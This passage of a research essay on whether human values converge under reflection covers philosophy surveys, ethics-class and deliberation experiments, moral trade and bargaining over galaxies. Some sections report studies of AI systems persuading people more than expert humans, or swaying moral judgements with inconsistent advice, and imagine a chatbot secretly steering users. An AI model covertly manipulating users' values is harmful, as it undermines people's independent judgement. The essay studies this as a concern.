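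Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers that the same people gave in 2009 and 2020. Most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points relative to their rivals, though virtue ethics gained 4.4 points and consequentialism lost 4.0. These are net changes, so people who switched in opposite directions cancel out. Still, the figures show little sign that these philosophers are converging on one theory. Career incentives may partly explain this, since a philosopher can build a career by defending an unusual view but not by agreeing with everyone else. People with no reputation at stake might converge more.

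### A class on eating meat

Beginners may respond to arguments that professionals heard long ago. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested this with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half the discussion groups read an article against eating meat, and the rest read one by Singer arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each group then discussed its topic for 50 minutes. Cokelet and Singer expected students who read the article against eating meat to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

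About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had discussed charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The researchers also gave every student a $10 restaurant voucher, but the same share of voucher users in each group, 10%, bought something vegetarian.

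In the earlier study, vegetarians had taught all the classes on meat, and some students had watched a film with footage of factory farms, so the arguments may not have caused the change. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore used teachers with different diets and showed the film to only half the classes. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and it rose whether or not students were shown the film. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23% among students with vegetarian teachers and from 28% to 23% among the others. Only 113 of the students had usable receipts, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the teacher's diet.

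This is good evidence that moral arguments can change what people do as well as what they say, as motivational convergence requires. But students' purchases only loosely matched their opinions. After the class, 35% of the larger purchases by students who thought eating meat was unethical still contained meat, compared with 50% for students who didn't. The change may also be temporary. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and others with 215 students in ten economics classes. Half the classes learned about meat's effects on the climate and health, and the other half about economic inequality. Among the students who learned about meat, the share of purchases containing it fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. In the other classes it stayed roughly constant.

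The class also seems to have shifted students' average view without bringing their views closer together. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical was 0.12 in the meat group and −0.46 in the charity group. Views were about equally spread out in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1.65 in the meat group and 1.69 in the charity group.

A good argument also may not move people towards its conclusion. Students who had read Singer's case against luxuries were less inclined to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries than students who had read about meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the article may have provoked resistance, or that students had understood how much they would have to give up. The researchers had chosen meat as their main topic partly because most philosophers who write about it favour eating less factory-farmed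 meat, so they expected any effect to be in one direction. On a question that divides philosophers, the same kind of class might move students' views further apart.

### A weekend with political opponents

Discussion among people who start out disagreeing is a more direct test. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters received briefing materials checked by experts with opposing views. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Another 844 people answered essentially the same questions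 without attending.

Democrats and Republicans began at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. After the weekend, the parties were closer on 22 of these, and the change was statistically significant on 19, according to Stanford News (2021). Discussion itself seems to have mattered. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier experiments of this type, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

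Their term for this kind of change, "depolarization", covers both a shrinking gap between the parties and cases in which both parties end up on the same side of a proposal. Suppose the average Republican rating rises from 4 to 6 and the average Democratic rating from 7 to 9.5. Both parties now support the proposal, so this counts as depolarization, even though the gap has grown from 3 points to 3.5. Support from both parties is what counts for someone who wants a law passed, but the gap is more important for someone asking whether values converge.

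People's views on a policy can move closer together without any change in their ultimate values. Suppose one voter opposes more visas for farm workers because she wants to protect local wages, and another supports them because he cares about migrants' welfare. Both learn that few locals apply for these jobs, and they agree on a moderate increase. They have corrected a factual belief, but she still gives more weight to her neighbours and he still counts everyone equally. A researcher could test whether their values had changed by asking what they would want if the visas did lower local wages.

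The change in participants' policy views may not have lasted either. According to a PolicyEd teaching page, they eventually returned to their old views, though they were more likely to take part in civic life in the long run.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) tested an AI system as a mediator. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a social or political question. The system drafted statements for the group to endorse, the members criticised the one they liked best, and the system revised it. The research included 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared position. But a mediator can make a statement acceptable by leaving out whatever divides the group. For example, people who think animals have rights and people who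 think only humans matter could both endorse a statement in favour of cleaner farms.

### Agreement through persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, on how far a skilled persuader can move people in a few minutes. In the first, people in Britain rated a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a chat unrelated to politics.

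Randomly chosen members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. AI systems raised it by about 13. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In a later experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

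If such a system talked to everyone in the world and everyone came to agree with it, their agreement would be poor evidence that it was right. In this study, the debaters picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the AI systems argued for the same ones. Nobody had to establish that the positions were correct. If a system is nearly as good at arguing for the opposite side, its success mostly reflects its skill and its instructions. For example, if it could convince 48% of opponents when its position was right and 44% when it was wrong, learning that it had convinced someone should raise our confidence in the position from 50% to only about 52%.

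An earlier study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Participants read one answer or the other, and their own judgements tended to follow it. Most thought they would have reached the same judgement without the advice.

Reflection and persuasion both involve listening to arguments, but they differ in whether the outcome depends on the persuader's aims. If people with opposite advisers would end up with the same values, something other than the advisers explains the convergence. If people would instead adopt whatever values their advisers wanted, any convergence is due only to their having the same adviser, or advisers who wanted the same thing.

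The two can be hard to separate, because persuaders may work by supplying information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the unrestricted version. More information usually helps reflection, but not if it all comes from one side. A juror who hears five times as much from the prosecution as from the defence knows more about the case than one who hears little from either, but may still be more likely to convict an innocent person.

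These experiments measured opinions on British policies right after short written conversations, so we can't conclude that AI systems could change someone's deepest values, or that the changes would last. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If most of the world took moral advice from a few systems with similar leanings, surveys might show values converging even if independent reflection would have led people to different values. The donor who trusts later generations would then be trusting whoever trained the systems, and the campaigner could lose his converts to a stronger persuader.

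### A test with repeated reflection

A more direct experiment would run the same process of reflection many times and compare the views it led to. People can't repeat their first encounter with an argument, so the experimenters would need separate groups with matching values. Suppose they recruit 400 devout Catholics and 400 secular utilitarians and divide them into eighty groups of ten, each either all Catholic or all utilitarian. The groups meet weekly for a year, with no contact between them. Each group has an AI adviser and reads the same library of arguments in a random order. Half the advisers quietly favour one moral view, and half favour its main rival.

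To measure values rather than factual beliefs, the experimenters would describe pairs of possible worlds, state all the relevant facts, and ask participants which world is better. In one pair, everyone in the first world is blissfully happy but deceived about their whole history, while people in the second are less happy and know the truth. Each group's answers to many such questions would give it a position, and the experimenters could calculate the typical distance between any two groups.

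The table shows what different hypotheses predict, using invented distances. The first two columns compare groups whose advisers have the same leaning.

| | Same outlook | Different outlooks | Same outlook, opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| After a year, if both outlooks lead to the same values | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After a year, if only people who share an outlook converge | 5 | 40 | 5 |
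| After a year, if reflection is a random walk | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| After a year, if advisers determine the result | 5 | 5 | 40 |

In the random-walk row, reflection adds 875 to the squared distance between any two groups, so a distance of 5 grows to 30 and a distance of 40 grows to about 50. In the last row, if an experimenter gave every group the same adviser, the figures would be the same as if both outlooks led to the same values, so the third column is essential to tell these cases apart. Real results would probably be a mixture. For instance, if the distance between different outlooks fell from 40 to 25, reflection might have settled some questions and left others open.

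The experiment would need some groups to answer the questions twice without reflecting in between, because people who give extreme answers on one day often give milder ones on another, which could look like convergence. The experimenters should also vary the order and wording of the questions, given how much these affected the philosophers, and test everyone again a year after the meetings end. Because members of a group influence one another, 800 people would provide only 80 independent results.

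If Catholics and utilitarians did reach the same values, this could be because all reflective minds would, or only because both groups are human. Researchers could run AI systems from many more starting points and repeat each run thousands of times, but today's language models have learned from much of the same human writing. Systems trained on separate bodies of text would be more informative, though they could still all share a bias.

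A year may also be too short to show where reflection eventually leads, but measuring the groups several times would help. If reflection is a random walk, groups that start at the same point should be about twice as far apart after twelve months as after three. If something is pulling them together, the gap should level off.

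## Bargaining theory and compromise among groups that do not converge

People whose values never converge can still make agreements that each of them thinks improve the world. Suppose environmentalists mainly want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems, while total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the environmentalists keep the Earth and the utilitarians settle distant galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, call such bargains the most likely way to get close to the best feasible future. Only some people would then need to converge on good values, and Forethought has in mind minorities as small as about one person in a million.

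### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends who make a deal without changing each other's moral views. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to help the poor but doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up a little convenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor, while Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

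Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He calls it "pure" if both sides think the result is morally better. If a vegetarian paid a stranger to give up meat, the trade would be "mixed", because the stranger would do it for the money.

People who directly oppose each other can still trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both may prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two opposed gifts as equivalent to a single $500 gift to their own side, and should accept the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

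What people will accept depends on what would happen without a deal. Suppose two people plan to spend Sunday on separate projects, which each rates at 5. If they both worked on her project, she would rate the result at 10 and he would rate it at 4. If they both worked on his, the ratings would be reversed. Neither will agree to simply join the other's project, but tossing a coin to choose one gives each an expected rating of 7. They could also take turns if the opportunity came up every week, or the person whose project they chose could redirect some charitable giving to a cause the other prefers.

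Moral trades are rare today, partly because they require an unusual amount of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul avoids meat when she isn't there. Ord calls this factual trust, and the friends could strengthen it by each putting up money that they would lose if they broke the deal. She also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Contracts can't help with this "counterfactual trust", since Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Some people might even start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

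Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that opposing campaigns may also fail to compromise because each overestimates its own effectiveness, or because people donate to political causes to show which side they are on. Better information would help with overconfidence, but someone who gives to show her loyalty has little to gain from agreeing with an opponent to cancel both gifts.

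### What advanced AI would change

Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains as large as those from ordinary trade, which made cities and modern technology possible. Forethought is more hopeful about a world with superintelligent AI. People might be able to make unbreakable contracts, which would largely solve the problem of factual trust. Each person could also have a huge number of AI delegates searching for deals, at a tiny cost compared with the gains. Counterfactual trust might matter less if people traded resources instead of promises about their behaviour, because the buyer of a galaxy knows that she didn't own it before.

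People would still have many reasons to trade. One group might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos. Some people might care most about our own solar system, or want benefits for people alive today, while others don't mind where or when they receive resources. People could also differ in how much risk they accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

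Distance would make some of these deals hard to negotiate and enforce. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, is about 110 million light-years across. Tomasik calculates that if civilizations at its edge sent representatives by radio to a congress at the centre, they would wait 110 million years to hear the decision. Checking that the rulers of another galaxy had kept their promises could be harder still, because they might destroy the inspectors. He therefore thinks space would be easiest to divide up before anyone settles it. Even then, an agreement would last only if the settlers' AI systems kept the same goals for billions of years.

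The greater danger is that AI lets a few people take nearly all the power. Suppose 1% of people hold the correct values and those in power are a random sample. If a thousand people share power, at least one of them almost certainly holds the correct values. If only ten people share it, the chance is about 10%. In practice it would probably be lower, since people who seek power may have worse values than average. Even perfect contracts do not help a group that has no one in power to bargain for it.

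### A thousand galaxies

How much a minority can gain from trade depends mostly on what everyone else wants. Suppose two groups, one with 99% of the power and the other with 1%, have 1,000 galaxies to divide. The minority has linear values, so twice as many galaxies are twice as good, and it places no value on galaxies that the majority uses.

First suppose that one galaxy gives the majority everything it wants. If the groups divide the galaxies in proportion to their power, the minority gets ten galaxies, or 1% of what it wants. The majority gets 990 and has no use for 989 of them. If the minority can trade for those, it ends up with 999 galaxies, or 99.9% of what it wants.

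The minority has to offer something in return, which is difficult if the majority already has everything it wants. But the majority might prefer a particular galaxy that the minority owns, or want more wealth now, before anyone can reach the other galaxies. A small payment could be enough, since the spare galaxies are useless to their owners. If millions of people own them separately, competition between sellers should keep the price low. A single negotiator for the whole majority could demand far more, such as having the minority fill half of the 989 galaxies with monuments to the majority's heroes. The minority would then get only about 50% of what it wants.

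Now suppose the majority's values are linear too, and each group thinks the other's use of a galaxy is worthless. If all the galaxies are equally useful to both, neither group has a reason to give any up, so the minority keeps its ten galaxies and gets 1% of what it wants.

These cases have very different implications for someone who wants to spread the minority's values. In the second case, doubling the minority's share of power gets it ten more galaxies, or one percentage point of what it wants. In the first case, doubling its share adds almost nothing, because trade would already have given it 99.9%. Its outcome there depends on whether it is represented at all. If it has a 50% chance of holding any power when the groups bargain, raising that chance to 60% increases the expected share of what it wants by about ten percentage points.

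This also explains why concentrated power is so damaging in the first case. A reader commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse points out that a random group of ten rulers contains, on average, the same fraction of people with good values as a group of a thousand. If value is proportional to the minority's share of power, concentrating power makes no difference on average. But if a small share is enough to secure nearly all the value through trade, a larger share in 10% of cases can't make up for having no share in the other 90%.

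Reality might fall between the two cases, with several groups competing for whatever the easily satisfied majority doesn't need. Forethought's rough guess is that if one in *N* people is altruistic, altruists would make up something like ten in *N* of the people whose values are approximately linear. For example, if one person in 100 is altruistic, about one in ten people with linear values would be. If all the altruists have linear values, then about a tenth of the whole population does.

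The guess takes into account that few people today have preferences about what happens on a cosmic scale, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. It also takes into account that many others might develop linear preferences after more reflection, or once wealth has satisfied their other desires. The correct view would get the altruists' full share only if they all agreed on it. If they split evenly among five incompatible views, it would get only a fifth of that share.

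The table shows how fully the minority gets what it wants in each case, assuming that groups with linear values acquire the spare galaxies in proportion to their power.

| Who else has linear values | Minority has 1% of power | Minority has 2% of power |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Groups with another 9% of power | 10% | 18–20% |
| Everyone | 1% | 2% |

In the middle row, the minority gets 18% if its new members come from the easily satisfied majority and 20% if they come from rival groups with linear values. A campaign therefore gains the most in this case. Trade multiplies the value of the minority's share by about ten, but the minority still has to compete for the galaxies. Someone who expects this much competition has reason to use a higher figure for what a campaign can achieve in the worked example about survival and values work.

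### What happens if nobody agrees

So far the alternative to trade has been a peaceful division, but it could be a fight that one group wins outright. Tomasik imagines that deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild, are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, so if each rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and variety than about the number of insects, so the two sides could agree to preserve what the ecologists care about most and remove much of the suffering elsewhere. If each rates this compromise at 60, both should prefer it to the race.

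In the first galaxy case, the majority gains from a deal if the alternative is a fight. It wants only one galaxy, but it has a 1% chance of losing the fight and getting none. By letting the minority have the other 999, it can guarantee that it gets the one it wants. Tomasik compares this to buying insurance.

Fighting can also waste resources, so the groups have to decide how to divide what they save by making peace. Suppose both groups have linear, incompatible values and a fight would destroy 200 of the 1,000 galaxies. If they fight, the minority gets eight of the remaining 800 on average, and the majority gets 792. If they make peace and divide the 200 they save in proportion to their power, the minority gets ten galaxies in total. But under a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. They then split the savings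 equally, and the minority gets 108. So the minority could get 1% or nearly 11% of what it wants depending on the rule, even with the same values and the same chance of victory.

Tomasik thinks bargains will inevitably depend on power, meaning each side's chance of winning if it kept fighting. That chance depends partly on how much each side is expected to grow. He thinks concern for wild animals could spread widely, so he wouldn't accept too little for it in an early compromise. Some groups may refuse any compromise. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, a brain made from 500 galaxies is worth 250,000 to her and one made from 1,000 is worth a million. She would rather have a 50% chance of all 1,000 galaxies, worth 500,000 on average, than be certain of getting 500.

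The timing of a bargain matters too. Consider a man who wants a long, comfortable life and, after that, as many galaxies as possible. According to Forethought, a guarantee of comfort might give someone like this most of what he wants today, so he might ask for little else in return for giving up his claim to distant space. Once he is rich, only more galaxies would satisfy him. Early bargaining could therefore be much better for altruists with linear values, provided they already know what they want. But they may not have reflected enough to know, and a binding agreement could stop them from changing course later.

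### Goods that serve two views at once

Groups that want the same galaxies can sometimes share them instead of dividing them. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both, even when one view's ideal use of them is mostly worthless on the other. Hedonists care only about bliss, for example, while another group might care mainly about wisdom. If each controls half the galaxies and uses them separately, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they instead create a single society of people who are both very happy and very wise, each might get 90%.

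The quality of such a "hybrid good" is especially important to a small minority. In the earlier case where both groups have linear values, suppose a hybrid galaxy is worth 90% as much to each group as a galaxy devoted entirely to its own aims. The majority could keep 900 galaxies for itself and share 100 hybrid ones with the minority. By its own standards, the majority would still have the equivalent of 990 galaxies. The minority would have the equivalent of 90 instead of ten, so trade could give it up to 9% of what it wants. If hybrids were 99% as good, the groups could make all 1,000 galaxies hybrids, and the minority could get 99%. If they were only 50% as good, neither group would gain from them.

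Some improvements are probably close to the favourable end of this range. If treating digital minds well required the majority to give up only 0.5% of what it wants, a minority with 1% of all resources could compensate the majority for the loss. Compensation might not even be necessary. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* suggests that fairly little concern for suffering might achieve a lot. If most people cared about digital minds just enough to accept a 0.5% loss, they would make the change themselves. Spreading weak concern widely could then do more than winning a few passionate supporters.

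Forethought is much less optimistic when both views are linear and very specific about what is best. For example, the two hedonists with a galaxy both need matter and energy, and a compromise between their ideal minds might be a poor use of those resources by either standard.

For the same reason, people with similar views may gain the least from trading with each other. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is extremely important, but they worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie can't worship both gods at once, so she and Bob have little to offer each other, but either of them could agree to protect a forest that Claudia loves in return for her help with a temple. Still, Annie shouldn't necessarily prefer a world full of Claudias. If she thinks worshipping Bob's god is 60% as good as worshipping her own, she gets a good deal of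 value from his temples without any trade, though she gets none if she thinks it is worthless or blasphemous.

### Threats

Bargaining can also make the future worse. A group might commit to doing something that others consider terrible unless those others hand over resources. Whether the target gives in or refuses, it does worse than if the two groups had never met, whereas both sides of an ordinary trade expect to do better. Groups with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

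If groups carry out some threats, the harm could outweigh all the gains from trade, even if threats use only a small fraction of resources, because intense suffering may take far fewer resources to produce than anything as good as the suffering is bad. The risk is especially high on views that give extra weight to suffering. It is also especially high on views that limit how good things can get but not how bad, if we total goods and bads separately.

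For each type of view, the table gives Forethought's conclusion about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future if a view of that type were correct. The middle column assumes that threats use up a small but meaningful fraction of resources. On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good things can get.

| Correct view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
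| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | More promising |
| Bounded, totals goods and bads separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | More promising |
| Unbounded, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually resource-compatible | Unlikely if other views are also linear and incompatible |
| Unbounded, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely if other views are also linear and incompatible |

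Preventing threats improves the prospects of most bounded views, so Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent them, even at considerable sacrifice. It also recommends setting aside a small fraction of resources for views that are easy to satisfy. In a universe of 1,000 galaxies, a group with linear values would lose only 0.1% of what it wants by giving one galaxy to people who need no more than that. If we are unsure which view is correct, giving up such a small share protects us against having chosen the wrong one.

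How to prevent threats is less clear. Forethought isn't confident that all groups would accept a law against them or that such a law would last. A group that expected to profit from threats would have a reason to oppose it. Promises to share the gains from peace equally could also backfire, since a group would then gain more by making the alternative to peace more destructive. Forethought has not studied threats in depth, so the table's middle column is more useful for showing which views are vulnerable than for predicting what will happen.

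### When the majority can forbid the trade

A minority could also lose nearly everything through an ordinary vote. In the first galaxy case, the majority needs only one galaxy but might still ban what the minority wants to do with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. A hedonist might argue that these laws forbid some of the best experiences money can buy. A future majority that found artificial bliss distasteful could likewise outlaw it everywhere. The majority would give up almost nothing it wanted for itself, while the minority's share of what it wants would fall from 99.9% to zero.

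Voters may have little reason to consider that loss. Forethought notes that people sometimes vote to show loyalty to a group, and voting to ban something unpopular is an easy way to do that. A minority that can trade votes may still be able to prevent the ban. Ord points out that small parties already do this when they hold the balance of power, by supporting several government bills in return for the one policy they care about most. A minority with 1% of the votes will rarely hold the balance of power, so it might need constitutional protection or territory of its own.

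But we shouldn't want to protect minorities from every ban. If a small group wanted to create digital minds and torture them, a ban would prevent enormous harm. A rule that let each group do whatever it liked in its own galaxies would permit the torture, while simple majority rule could forbid the torture but also forbid creating blissful minds. People could try to forbid only clear cruelty, but they would need to agree on which minds can suffer. Moral trade still requires some moral agreement, because people must decide what nobody may do before they start trading.

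### Competing to spread values

The possibility of compromise also changes the case for spreading values. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) considers attempts to make people care more about animals, God, their ancestors or one another, in the hope that the change will last and eventually affect how society uses its resources. He thinks this is unlikely to be a reasonable goal, partly because success seems far-fetched to him, but mainly because he thinks success wouldn't be particularly desirable.

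Christiano persuaded Tomasik to reject a kind of competition that Tomasik's later note on Reducing Suffering describes as defection in a prisoner's dilemma with many participants. Each participant does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

For example, suppose ten groups of equal size can each spend their money on reducing extinction risk or on campaigning for converts. Humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, plus one percentage point for each group that works on survival. A group that campaigns instead increases its share of the future by two percentage points, taken equally from the other nine. If all ten work on survival, each can expect 60% of a tenth, or 6% of the future. If one of them campaigns, the chance of survival falls to 59% but its share rises to 12%, so it can expect about 7.1%. The other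 groups have the same incentive. If they all campaign, their efforts cancel out and each can expect only 5%.

Tomasik had considered a similar objection in the original essay. He replied that if he gave up survival work, very few people would follow his example, and most would go on trying to survive for their own reasons. That may be true, but every group in the example reasons the same way. Asking each group to be generous may not help, so he suggested building institutions that make cooperation worthwhile. Groups that deal with each other repeatedly can also start by cooperating and stop helping those that don't reciprocate.

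A group's incentive to campaign for converts depends on what people want from the future. If most people are easily satisfied and trade works well, a group that is already represented gains almost nothing from extra converts. If everyone's values are linear and incompatible, one group can gain a galaxy only if another loses it. The groups would then all benefit from agreeing to stop campaigning, much as Rebecca and Christopher benefit from sending their money to Oxfam.

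The argument is weaker when some of those affected cannot bargain. A compromise between existing groups gives animals and digital minds only as much as those groups want to give them. Rivals of someone who campaigns for digital minds may think she is just seeking a larger share for her own group, but if she stops, there may be nobody else to bargain for digital minds. She could still prefer trade to campaigning if she can pay for digital minds to be treated better, as Victoria pays to reduce the number of animals that suffer.

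Not all attempts to change people's values are competitive in this way. Tomasik still endorses helping people reflect, and objects only to purely self-promotional campaigns, which use up money that could go to projects that benefit everyone. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, he gives the example of an activist against the death penalty. Even many of her opponents may be glad to hear evidence and clear reasoning, but if she relies on deceptive images or smears, her opponents lose as much as her side gains.

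Whether persuasion harms someone by their own values depends on whether they want to be open to it, as well as on the method used. Tomasik imagines a farmer who believes that black Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Even a sound argument would count as a harm by the farmer's present values. Tomasik replies that any compromise weighted by power would be over 99% against slavery, and that the farmer might agree to listen in return for a couple of shirts. This reply depends on slavery's opponents being much stronger. If they were weaker, a compromise weighted by power could leave people enslaved, and the opponents would have good reason to keep arguing whether or not the farmer wanted to listen.

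For less extreme disagreements, a donor could ask whether people on the other side would help pay for the project. Supporters and opponents of creating vast numbers of happy people might both fund a course that presents the best arguments for each view, because each side expects to learn something or do well in a fair debate. Neither would pay for a chatbot that secretly steers users towards the other's conclusion.
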